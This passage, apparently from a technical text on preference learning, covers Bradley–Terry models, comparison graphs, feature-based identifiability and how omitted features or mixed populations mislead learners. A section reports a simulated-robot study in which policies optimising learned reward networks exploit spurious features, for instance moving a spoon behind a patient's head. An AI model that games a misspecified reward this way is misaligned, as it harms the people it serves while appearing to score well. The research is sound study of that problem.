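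This changes which set of comparisons is best. For seven states and a reliable agent, the chain settled all 15 unseen pairs and the star settled none. Any two outer states of the star are two links apart, while unseen pairs in the chain are two to six links apart, 3.3 on average. When choices vary but are all fairly close to even, the star therefore gives more precise estimates of the unseen differences. But if the central state nearly always wins, p(1 − p) is small and the star loses this advantage. If it wins 99% of the time, 100 choices give a standard error of about 1 on a single link.

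*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) established that the square root of the resistance governs how the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved an error bound for the Bradley–Terry model on general graphs. With n states, and with high probability for all pairs at once, the error in the estimated utility difference between states i and j is at most a constant times

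√(R(i, j) log n) + (log n)² / λ₂.

Here R(i, j) is the effective resistance between the two states. The spectral gap, λ₂, measures how well connected the whole graph is. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if there is a bottleneck. The bound assumes that the true utilities stay within a fixed range and that λ₂ grows faster than (log n)².

Earlier bounds became much weaker when some states had many more comparisons than others, or required conditions that are hard to check. This bound allows very uneven data. If each pair of the n states has its own independent probability of being compared, the estimates converge for all pairs as long as n times the smallest probability grows faster than (log n)². For 100,000 states, (log n)² is about 130, but the theorem doesn't give the constants needed to calculate how many other states each one must be compared with.

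Han and colleagues also show that in a well-connected graph where the agent compares each pair at most once, the resistance between two states is close to 1/d + 1/d′, where d and d′ are their numbers of opponents. The precision for an unseen pair therefore depends mostly on the state with fewer opponents. If the first state has 20 opponents and the second has 5, the resistance is about 0.25. A single near-even choice has a variance of about 4, so the standard error of the log-odds is about 1. Giving the first state another hundred opponents would barely reduce this error.

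The second term in the bound covers errors that resistance does not measure. Suppose the agent never compares states 1 and 2, but compares each of them 100 times with each of 10,000 other states. In an example of this kind, Han and colleagues find a random error of 3/√(10,000 × 100) = 0.003 in the estimated difference between states 1 and 2, and a systematic error of about 3/(4 × 100) = 0.0075. Comparing them with more states reduces only the random error. The true difference is 1.39, so neither error is large enough to change the ranking, but a confidence interval based on resistance alone would be shifted by the systematic error.

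### Noise that differs from pair to pair

All these calculations assume that a given utility difference produces the same frequency in every pair, but some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose people are choosing between three flats. Flat B has one more room than flat C, which is obvious. Flat A has much lower heating bills than C and is the best of the three, but few people check the bills. If 60% of people choose A over C, A might be only slightly better, or its advantage might be large but hard to see.

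Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds for a pair as

log-odds = η + β(u(A) − u(B)),

where β measures how much attention the agent gives to the difference between the two states, and η is a bias towards one of them that doesn't depend on utility, for example because it comes first in a list. If β is the same for every pair and there is no bias, the log-odds still add along a path, and the only effect is to rescale the utilities. If β varies, the learner can get the ranking wrong.

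In Xing's main example, A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting of the attention levels, the agent takes A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so it usually takes the better state in every pair. If the learner has seen only the choices involving C, it subtracts the log-odds of B over C (2.0) from those of A over C (0.4) and predicts that the agent would take B over A 83% of the time. The agent actually prefers A and would take it 60% of the time. More data of the same kind would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

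Observing A against B directly doesn't fully solve the problem. If the learner fits a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of choices from all three pairs, it gets utilities of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so it still ranks B first. A learner that used only which state won more often in each pair would get the correct order.

Xing proves that this ambiguity extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. If there is no bias and attention can differ from pair to pair in unknown ways, the data are fitted exactly by any utilities that give the higher value to the more frequently chosen option in each observed pair. For each pair, the learner can divide the observed log-odds by the proposed utility difference and treat the result as the attention, β. The diner's choices fit utilities of 2 for the soup, 1 for the salad and 0 for the curry, with attention of 1.10 to the soup and salad pair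 and 0.20 to the soup and curry pair. They also fit utilities of 2, 0 and 1, which rank the curry above the salad, with attention of 0.55 and 0.41.

The frequencies therefore give only the orderings, without the extra information that settled the comparison in the star. The learner can still rank A above C in the chain, because a directed path leads from A to C, but it can't infer how often A would be chosen over C. If the bias can also differ from pair to pair without restriction, any utilities fit the data, and the learner can't recover even the orderings.

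Variation in the states themselves can cause similar errors, as Thurstone recognised. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example where people judge B better than A 71% of the time and C better than B 71% of the time. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but the percentages match because people's impressions of C vary more. Suppose the diner's impression of the curry varies four times as much as her impressions of the soup and the salad, perhaps because the cook changes. Thurstone's formula then puts the curry 1.04 units below the soup and the salad only 0.95 units below it, so she likes the salad slightly more than the curry on average. These spreads are hard to learn from frequencies, and Thurstone's full law also gives each pair its own correlation. The law therefore has more unknowns than there are pairs, so the frequencies can't determine them all even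 if the agent compares every pair.

Assumptions between these extremes preserve some of the information. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models in which the frequency depends on the utility difference divided by a distance between the two states. The distance can differ from pair to pair, but it must obey the usual rules for distances, including that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The paper proves that choice probabilities fit such a model exactly when they satisfy a form of moderate transitivity. In our chain, this condition still implies that A beats C at least 60% of the time. In the star, the diner could prefer either the curry or the salad, but if she prefers the salad, she chooses it over the curry at most 60% of the time.

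The learner can test for uneven noise if the graph has loops. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop must add up to zero. Chains and stars have no loops, so the test can't be used on them. Xing applied it to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs among 32 models. Inconsistency around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

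So no single set of utilities fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and Bradley–Terry still describes most of the variation. Uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many people and many questions. Passing the test would not prove that the utilities are right. If people give a fixed bonus to answers in a familiar format, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop, but the estimated utilities include the bonus.

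Response times could help distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to see. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Because these were judgements about angles, the experiment does not show that response times work as well for preferences.

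## Features shared between states

The learner can sometimes rank two states without a path of comparisons between them if it knows the states' features, such as the price and distance of a meal, and the agent gives each feature the same weight in every choice.

The features of a state s form a list of numbers, x(s), and the weights form another list, w. With d features, the utility of the state is the weighted sum

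u(s) = w · x(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + w_d x_d(s).

The utility difference between A and C is then w · (x(A) − x(C)), so for a given w it depends only on the pair's feature difference, x(A) − x(C). Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, point out that fitting such a model with Bradley–Terry noise amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences.

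### What frequencies settle

Suppose the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the learner knows the exact choice frequencies for every observed pair. Each pair then gives one equation, in which the log-odds equal w times the pair's feature difference. If the target pair's feature difference lies in the span of the observed ones, meaning that it is a sum of multiples of them, the same combination of the observed log-odds gives the log-odds for the target pair.

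If the target's feature difference lies outside the span of the observed ones, the frequencies don't determine the target pair's ranking. Some vector v then has a zero dot product with every observed feature difference but a nonzero one with the target's. Adding a multiple of v to the weights changes the target pair's log-odds without changing any of the observed log-odds, and a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses the target pair's ranking. So the target utility difference is identifiable exactly when the target's feature difference is in the span. The same argument works for Gaussian noise, or any other known noise that lets the learner convert a frequency into a utility difference.

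To check the condition, the learner can write the observed feature differences as the rows of a matrix and see whether adding the target's as another row increases the rank. (A similar test applies to rewards that an agent collects over several steps.)

Bower and Balzano prove that all the weights are identifiable exactly when the feature differences span the whole d-dimensional space. Ranking a single target pair requires less. For example, if the agent has only chosen between meals of the same cuisine, the learner cannot infer how much cuisine matters, but it can still rank two unseen meals that share a cuisine.

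The condition can also fail when every feature varies. Suppose the features are how cheap a meal is and how close it is, and in every observed pair the cheaper meal is also closer, by one kilometre for each dollar saved. The feature differences are then all multiples of (1, 1), so the choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. The learner can't tell whether the agent would walk an extra kilometre to save a dollar, because (1, −1) is not in the span of the observed differences.

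A slight departure from this pattern makes the pair identifiable in theory but not in practice. If the observed feature differences are (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the target (1, −1) equals 20 times the second minus 19 times the first. With 100 near-even choices for each observed pair, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2 for each observed pair but about 5.5 for the target pair. The learner would need about 12,000 choices for each observed pair to reduce the target's standard error to 0.5.

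### What orderings settle

If the learner knows only which state the agent prefers in each pair, it has inequalities instead of equations. Each observed preference gives w · (x(winner) − x(loser)) > 0, where x(winner) − x(loser) is the feature difference. The learner can add these inequalities and multiply them by positive numbers, but multiplying by a negative number reverses them. So the learner can infer that the agent prefers A to C if x(A) − x(C) is a sum of positive multiples of observed feature differences. These sums make up the cone of the observed feature differences.

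Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, shows that the pair can't be settled any other way. If the target's feature difference is outside the cone, some weights give every observed feature difference a value of at least zero and the target's a value below zero. The learner can add to these a small enough multiple of any weights that fit every choice strictly. The sum also fits every choice strictly, but still ranks C above A.

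The orderings therefore imply A over C exactly when x(A) − x(C) is in the cone, and C over A exactly when x(C) − x(A) is. If neither is, the ranking is open. (This assumes that A and C differ in at least one feature, since otherwise the model predicts a tie, and that some weights fit the record.)

### Ranking states across a gap in the graph

Consider four states with two features each:

A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 2), D = (0, 1).

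The agent has compared only A with B and C with D, and it prefers A and C. The feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so these orderings imply only that both weights are positive. The feature difference between A and C is (2, −2), which equals 2 × (1, 0) − 2 × (0, 1). It is in the span of the two known differences, but neither it nor its reverse, (−2, 2), is in their cone. Weights of 2 and 1 put A above C, while weights of 1 and 2 put C above A.

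The features reduce the number of rankings that fit the two choices from six to four: ABCD, ACBD, CADB and CDAB. The feature difference between A and C is twice the one between B and D, so the agent must prefer A to C if it prefers B to D. If the agent chose B over D at a third junction, the learner could infer that it prefers A to C, even though no directed path would lead from A to C.

The two orderings also determine the agent's preference between some states it has never encountered. It must prefer a state with features (3, 1) to one with features (1, 0), because their feature difference, (2, 1), is in the cone. A comparison graph alone can't rank a state that has no comparisons.

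Suppose the agent takes A over B 75% of the time and C over D 60% of the time. The odds are 3 and 1.5, so the weights are ln 3 = 1.099 and ln 1.5 = 0.405. The log-odds of A over C are 2 ln 3 − 2 ln 1.5 = 2 ln 2 = 1.386, which gives odds of 4, so the agent should take A over C 80% of the time even though no path of comparisons connects the two states.

| Pair | Feature difference | Odds | Predicted frequency |
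|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | (2, −2) | 4 | 80% |
| A over D | (2, −1) | 6 | 86% |
| B over C | (1, −2) | 1.33 | 57% |
| B over D | (1, −1) | 2 | 67% |

Gaussian noise also gives 80% for A over C. Weaker assumptions are enough to infer the direction of the preference. If a larger utility difference always produces a higher frequency, and the relationship is the same for every pair, then 75% and 60% imply that w₁ is greater than w₂, so the agent prefers A to C.

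The prediction is less precise than the one for a chain of comparisons. With 100 choices for each observed pair, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.62, which gives an interval from 54% to 93%. The standard error was 0.31 for a chain with the same two frequencies and the same number of choices. It is twice as large here because the states in the target pair differ by two units of each feature, while those in the observed pairs differ by only one, so the learner has to double both observed log-odds and therefore their errors.

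Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, give a similar example with five states. The comparison graph has two disconnected parts, but their method can still relate the utilities in one part to those in the other, because the features of some states are combinations of the features of others.

### One feature for each state

The graph conditions from the earlier sections are special cases of the span and cone conditions, in which each state has its own indicator feature that is 1 for that state and 0 for every other state. Each weight is then the utility of one state. The feature difference of a pair has 1 in one state's place, −1 in the other's, and 0 everywhere else. Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as logistic regression on these differences.

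If a path joins A to C through B, the feature differences of A–B and B–C add up to that of A–C, the target, because the entries for B cancel. The target is therefore in the span of the observed feature differences. If no path joins A to C, let v be 1 for every state in A's piece of the graph and 0 for all others. Both states in any observed pair belong to the same piece, so the dot product of v with each observed feature difference is 0. But the dot product of v with the target is 1, so the target is outside the span.

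The cone condition likewise becomes the directed-path condition. If a directed path leads from A to C, adding the arrows along it gives the target's feature difference with only positive multiples. If no such path exists, we can use the upper and lower groups from the earlier proof to set the weights, with 1 for every state in C's upper group and 0 for every state in A's lower group. Then no winner scores below its loser, but A scores below C, so the target is outside the cone.

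Effective resistance generalises too. For a target feature difference δ, the variance of the estimated log-odds is approximately

δ · M⁻¹δ, where M = Σ np(1 − p) δₖδₖᵀ.

The sum runs over the observed pairs, δₖ is the feature difference of pair k, and n and p are that pair's number of choices and frequency. If M has no inverse but the target is in the span, a pseudoinverse is used instead. With indicator features, the formula gives the effective resistance between the two states. With the example's two features, it gives 4/18.75 + 4/24 = 0.38, and the square root of this is the standard error of 0.62.

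### Fewer features settle more pairs

With d features, d comparisons whose feature differences are independent are enough to determine the preference between every other pair, however many states there are. With one feature, such as price, a single choice of the cheaper meal implies that the agent always prefers the cheaper meal. If each of n states has its own indicator feature, the learner needs at least n − 1 observed pairs. Using fewer features therefore lets the learner infer more preferences, but only because it assumes that states with the same features are equally good and that the same weights apply to every state.

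For example, a learner might use only the sum of each state's two features, which gives A and C a value of 2 and B and D a value of 1.

| Features | Fitted frequencies for A over B and C over D | Prediction for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two features | 67.5% and 67.5% | 50% |
| Both features separately | 75% and 60% | 80% |
| One indicator for each state | 75% and 60% | None |

The learner with one feature infers with certainty that A and C are tied, but its model fits the data poorly. If the two underlying frequencies were equal, 100 choices for each pair would produce a gap as large as the one between 75% and 60% only about 2% of the time. The learner with two features fits the frequencies perfectly, but two weights can fit any two frequencies, so the fit is no evidence for its model. Testing that model requires another comparison, such as A with D. If the agent chose A over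 D 50% of the time instead of the predicted 86%, the learner would have to reject either the features or the noise model.

The test can't detect an omitted feature that is the same within every observed pair. If C and D are both vegetarian and A and B are not, we can't learn how the agent feels about vegetarian food from comparisons of A with B and C with D. A learner can also learn its features with a neural network, which makes its assumptions harder to see.

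The weights may also change from pair to pair. Bower and Balzano analyse judgements of which of two US legislative districts has the more compact shape. People chose district A over B 100% of the time, B over C 67% and A over C only 70%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, so no fixed weights with the same noise in every pair can reproduce these frequencies. Bower and Balzano suggest that people compare two districts using only the features on which they differ most. They assume that the underlying ranking still uses all the features, so the learner has to build the target pair's full feature difference from differences that include only the features people used.

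They trained this model on 5,150 judgements of 94 pairs and tested it on people's rankings of larger groups of districts. Its rankings agreed with people's better than the ordinary feature model's did in six of seven test sets. In one of those six, the average rank correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.48. But in four of the 20 pairs that appeared in both kinds of data, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually ranked below the other in the larger groups. It is therefore unclear whether the learner should infer the ranking that predicts direct choices.

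### A free term for each state

If the features may leave something out, a free term for each state can cover it, so that u(s) = α(s) + w · x(s). However, the shared features then no longer link states that have no path of comparisons between them. Each free term is the weight of an indicator feature for its state, so the target's feature difference now includes a 1 for A and a −1 for C, and only a path of comparisons between A and C can produce these entries.

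In the four-state example, adding a constant to both α(C) and α(D) can again move the prediction for A over C anywhere between 0% and 100%. Fang and colleagues note that the free terms can absorb all features that stay the same across comparisons.

The learner can estimate a feature's weight when the feature changes between comparisons. Suppose the diner takes the soup over the salad 75% of the time when they cost the same, but 60% of the time when the soup costs two dollars more. The free terms are the same in both cases, so they cancel when we subtract one log-odds from the other. The difference is 0.69, or 0.35 per dollar. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a rank condition under which the free terms and the feature weights are all identifiable. But knowing the effect of price doesn't link separate pieces of the graph, so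 the learner still needs a path between the curry and the salad to find out how much the diner likes one compared with the other at equal prices.

A constraint on the free terms can restore the link only if it restricts the total utilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) use a model called covariate-assisted ranking, where covariates are features. They require the free terms to add up to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature. This makes the division between free terms and features unique, which is what they need because their comparison graphs are connected with high probability. But any list of utilities can be divided this way, so the constraint doesn't restrict the total utilities and can't restore the link.

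In our example, free terms of 0.2, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.4 for A, B, C and D satisfy both requirements. With weights of about 0.50 and 1.01, they reproduce the frequencies of 75% and 60%, but predict that the agent takes A over C only 35% of the time. The same constraint also allows all free terms to be zero, which gives the original prediction of 80%.

*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) uses a stronger constraint, that at most k of the n states have a non-zero free term. If the d features are varied enough, the free terms and weights are then identifiable from the utility differences as long as 2k + d + 1 ≤ n. With 20 states and two features, up to eight states can have non-zero free terms.

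This kind of constraint can link two groups of states. Suppose ten states have features (1, 0) to (10, 0), another ten have features (0, 1) to (0, 10), and the agent has made many choices within each group but none between them. Raising the value of every state in the second group by the same constant would require non-zero free terms for nearly all ten. If at most four of the 20 states can have non-zero free terms, the learner can rule out this shift and rank states from different groups. With two features and only two states in each group, as in our example, the learner cannot allow any non-zero free terms.

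Fan and colleagues also give a test of whether all the free terms are zero, which would mean the features are sufficient. Like the comparison of A with D, this test requires more observed differences than the model needs for a perfect fit.

### When a penalty chooses the answer

Instead of setting a strict limit, many learners penalize large parameters. Fan, Hou and Yu combine a penalty on the absolute size of the free terms with one on the squares of all the parameters. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) also uses a penalty when ranking recommendation algorithms, whose strengths can depend on features of the dataset. It gives each algorithm a free term and its own weights. Without a penalty, the model tends to produce a single overall ranking in which the features have little or no effect.

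In the four-state example, infinitely many combinations of weights and free terms reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. A very small penalty on the squares of the parameters picks out one of them, and which one depends on how the learner divides the penalty:

- If the penalty is much heavier on the free terms, they all go to zero and the agent should take A over C 80% of the time.
- If it is equal for all parameters, the prediction is 67%.
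- If it is much heavier on the weights, the prediction is 59%.

These predictions agree on which state the agent prefers, but they would disagree if C and D had features (0, 6) and (0, 5). The feature difference between C and D would be the same, so the two observed frequencies would still give the same weights. With a heavy penalty on the free terms, the model would now predict that the agent takes C over A 56% of the time, while with a heavy penalty on the weights, it would still predict that the agent takes A over C 59% of the time.

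Xing finds the same problem when attention varies between pairs. Explanations that predict the same frequencies have the same likelihood, meaning they fit the data equally well. A prior, which works much like a penalty, therefore can't recover the true utilities by itself, and neither can a larger model or more choices of the same kind.

A penalty can still be reasonable if the learner has evidence for it. If the free terms are small in the parts of the graph where the learner can estimate them, it might assume that they are small elsewhere. But estimates within a group can't show whether the agent likes the whole group more or less than its features suggest, so the learner has to assume that differences between groups resemble the differences within them.

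### How many comparisons features save

Jamieson and Nowak showed that a learner with d known features needs only about d log n well-chosen comparisons to rank n states. They assume that the agent has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers states closer to it. The learner needs so few comparisons because the number of possible rankings then grows in proportion to n^(2d), far more slowly than n!.

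| States and features | Possible rankings | Minimum number of comparisons in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 states, one feature | 22 | 5 |
| 7 states, two features | 197 | 8 |
| 7 states, no features | 5,040 | 13 |
| 100 states, two features | about 12 million | 24 |
| 100 states, no features | about 10^158 | 525 |

These minimums come from counting the possible outcomes, and with two or more features the learner may need more answers. In Jamieson and Nowak's method, the learner takes the states in random order and asks about a pair only if the features and earlier answers don't already settle it. This is essentially the cone condition. Once the learner has ranked k states, the chance that a given comparison with the next state is still unsettled is at most on the order of 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next state requires about 1/k new answers on average, and the total for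 n states is proportional to log n. In simulations with 100 states and between 1 and 100 features, the method never needed more than twice the counting minimum.

Randomly chosen pairs are much less useful if the learner sees only reliable orderings. With 100 states and two features, a random half of all the pairs has at most about a 25% chance of determining the complete ranking. The remaining uncertainty is usually about a few pairs of very similar states, and the random half is likely to omit at least one comparison needed to resolve it.

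Random pairs work better when choices vary, because the learner then has only d weights to estimate. Bower and Balzano prove that about d log d random comparisons are enough to keep the error in the weights below a fixed level if the feature differences are well spread and the utility differences are not too large. If people use only one feature in each comparison, the number rises to about d² log d. The number of comparisons needed to rank two states correctly is proportional to one over the square of the gap between their utilities.

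Saha and Rajkumar express the saving in terms of α, the number of states with independent features. For example, if 500 dishes come from ten families, and the features of the dishes in each family are multiples of one another, α is 10. They find that the learner needs about α log α different pairs, instead of about n log n for n states without features. In their simulations with ten such families, the number needed for a given accuracy stayed almost constant as the number of states rose from 20 to 500.

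This saving is in the number of pairs, not the number of choices. Their guarantee requires the agent to repeat each comparison a number of times that grows with log n, and the simulations used 1,000 repetitions. They also count the utilities as solvable once each unknown can be matched to a different equation, which isn't always enough. For example, feature differences of (1, 1) and (2, 2) give two equations that both involve both weights, but the second adds nothing to the first, as checking the span condition would show.

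*Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (2017) gives a bound of about d² log n pairs for a broader class of models, and finds that covering enough different pairs matters more than repeating each one. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* that about dn log³ n random comparisons are enough to learn the weights to a fixed accuracy. Their number grows with n, unlike Bower and Balzano's. The two results don't conflict, because each gives a number that is enough under its own assumptions, and neither proves that fewer would fail.

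The learner can further reduce the number of comparisons it needs by choosing pairs whose feature differences cover the directions that matter. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study this for people's judgements of language model responses. They show that comparing near-duplicates gives little information, and that some directions may remain unknown however many such comparisons people make. Their rule chooses pairs using a matrix similar to M above, with more emphasis on the directions that most affect the final model. In simulations, it did almost as well as a rule that used the true weights, and better than choosing pairs at random.

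Larger feature differences are also more informative, up to a point. In our example, a choice between A = (2, 0) and a state with features (0, 0) gives almost twice as much information about w₁ as a choice between A and B, even though the agent would take A 90% of the time instead of 75%. The information from each choice is greatest when the agent takes the better state about 92% of the time. It declines as the difference grows further, because the agent so rarely takes the worse state.

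These results assume adequate features, which are harder to obtain with real data. Saha and Rajkumar tested their method on people's preferences among 20 cars with six features each and 100 kinds of sushi with seven. It predicted these preferences more accurately than three other methods, two of which ignored the features. Bower and Balzano tested the ordinary feature model on judgements of which of two shoes was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable, using 960 features that a program had extracted from photographs. It predicted 73% to 80% of held-out answers when the shoes were clearly different, but only 58% to 60% when they were similar.

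In an experiment with 100 sounds, Jamieson and Nowak could separate the errors due to the features from those due to missing comparisons. They used people's judgements of how similar the sounds were to place each sound in a space with two or three dimensions, then ranked the sounds by their similarity to each sound in turn. With two dimensions, their method used 14.5% of the comparisons and ordered 31% of the pairs incorrectly. The positions, which were based on all the judgements, themselves gave the wrong order for 23% of the pairs, so most of the errors would have remained even if the method had used every comparison. A third dimension reduced these error rates only to 29% and 21%.

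## Wrong features and mixed preferences

Jamieson and Nowak could measure how many errors came from inaccurate features, but a learner that sees only some of the pairs usually can't. Its model may fit every observed comparison and still rank the target pair incorrectly. This can happen because the model lacks a relevant feature or the choices come from several people with different preferences.

### Leaving out a feature

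Suppose a diner chooses restaurants only by distance. As in the earlier example, the closer restaurant was also cheaper in every observed pair, by one dollar for each kilometre. She chose the closer one 75% of the time when the difference was one kilometre and 90% of the time when it was two. These are odds of 3 and 9, so each kilometre adds 1.099 to the log-odds. In the target pair, A is two dollars cheaper than C but two kilometres further away, so she would choose A only 10% of the time.

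| Features in the model | $1 cheaper, 1 km closer | $2 cheaper, 2 km closer | Prediction for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Price and distance | 75% | 90% | None |
| Price | 75% | 90% | 90% |

With both features, the learner can again infer only the sum of the two weights, so it can't determine the ranking. With price alone, it infers a weight of 1.099 per dollar and confidently ranks A first. It has no additional information, but it can give a definite ranking because it has only one weight to fit.

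Testing the model on new pairs won't reveal the error if the cheaper restaurant is also closer in those pairs, because price then predicts the diner's choices just as well as distance does. A better test would use two restaurants with the same price at different distances. The price model predicts that the diner would choose each one half the time, while the diner would usually choose the closer one.

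Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that omitting any factor that influences people's preferences leads to this kind of bias. Keeping both features doesn't solve the problem either, because a learner that penalises their weights equally splits the 1.099 evenly between them and predicts a tie between A and C. Dropping price instead of distance would have given the right answer, but the observed choices give no reason to drop one rather than the other. The learner needs other evidence of what the diner cares about.

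### Features that usually go together

Two features are rarely perfectly correlated, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens at lower correlations. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of language model responses with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They defined a response's utility as one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its score for following instructions, and labelled the response with the higher utility in each pair as better. They then trained a neural network on 15,000 of these pairs without giving it the scores.

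The correlation in the table is between the two score differences within each training pair. In a conflicting pair, one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences follow a bell curve, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
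|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rises, accuracy on familiar pairs falls by less than two points, while accuracy on conflicting pairs falls by almost seven. Conflicting pairs are harder even at zero correlation, probably because the two differences partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in utility. Unlimited data would identify the weights at any correlation below 1, so the problem is too little data. The problem is also common, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

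These errors become more serious when a machine searches for the state with the highest predicted utility. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements, trained a network to predict the comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the network's score.

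| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned score | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face, so moving it backwards towards the head also moved it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the backward movement, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In all three tasks, the network scored this kind of failed behaviour higher than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, even though it ranked over 90% of ordinary pairs correctly.

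Tien and colleagues also removed features. When the network could no longer observe the food, it learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth whether or not the food stayed on it, and the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the network needed the missing information to learn the reward, but the robot didn't need it to do the task. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved the result. But the researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had written the true reward. A network's accuracy on new pairs did not reliably predict the behaviour it produced, and some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

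### Features that count only in some pairs

Even a learner that has every relevant feature can infer the wrong preferences if people compare two states using only the features that differ most between them, as in Bower and Balzano's model.

Suppose three flats have these scores for size and quiet:

A = (3, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (2, 3).

A tenant gives each feature a weight of 0.5, so flats A, B and C have utilities of 1.5, 1 and 2.5, and C is the best. When she compares two flats, though, she looks only at the feature with the larger difference. That feature is size when she compares B with either A or C, so she chooses A over B with log-odds of 1.5 (82% of the time) and C over B with log-odds of 1 (73%).

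The ordinary feature model fits both frequencies exactly, with a weight of 0.5 for size and zero for quiet. It predicts she would take A over C 62% of the time. But A and C differ most in quiet, so she would actually take C 82% of the time.

The two observed differences are (3, 0) and (2, 0) on the feature she actually used, so they contain no information about the weight of quiet. A learner that correctly modelled how the tenant compares flats would therefore leave the ranking of A and C undetermined.

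Bower and Balzano's data on legislative districts include 48 sets of three districts in which people usually chose the first over the second and the second over the third. In 17 of these sets, people chose the first over the third less often than strong stochastic transitivity requires, although some of these violations may be sampling noise. Multiplying the odds would have overestimated how often people chose the first over the third in those 17 sets. But people did not usually choose the third over the first in any of the 48 sets, so a learner that inferred only the direction of the preference would never have been wrong.

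### People who choose between different pairs

Who is choosing can also be correlated with the features of the states. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask a chatbot about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. If most jargon-filled answers go to experts, the learner may conclude that everyone likes jargon. This happens because people choose their own questions, so it would not occur if the learner assigned questions to people at random.

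The researchers tested this with a public dataset in which people judged some chatbot responses by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. The two groups wrote very different questions. The researchers gave their models the standard each person had used and tested how well they predicted judgements of the other group's questions. When the standard always matched the type of question in training, all the models were right less than 55% of the time on mismatched cases. Including some mismatched cases in training improved all of them. A network with a separate output for each standard then did better than one that took the standard as an extra input.

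### Three populations with the same frequencies

Even if everyone faces the same pairs and the learner has no features to confuse, combining people's choices can hide the ranking of the target pair. Suppose a population chooses A over B two times in three and B over C two times in three. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, 2 × 2 = 4, and predicts that it would choose A over C 80% of the time. But if each person has a fixed ranking and always follows it, all of these populations fit the same two frequencies:

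| Rankings in the population | A over C | First choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| One third each ABC, BCA and CAB | 33% | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% |
| Two thirds ABC, one third CBA | 67% | A 67%, C 33% |
| One third each ABC, ACB and BAC | 100% | A 67%, B 33% |

In the first population, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent.

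Knowing who made each choice doesn't necessarily help. Suppose everyone chooses between A and B, then between B and C. In a population split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a third of people choose A and then B, which implies that they prefer A to C. Another third choose B both times, and the rest choose A and then C. Transitivity doesn't determine whether either of these groups prefers A to C. A population split equally among ABC, ACB and BAC gives the same pairs of answers in the same proportions, but everyone in it prefers A to C, compared with a third of the first population.

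The two frequencies do set a lower limit. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The people who fail to meet at least one of these two conditions make up at most (1 − P(A over B)) + (1 − P(B over C)) of the population. Everyone else prefers A to C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

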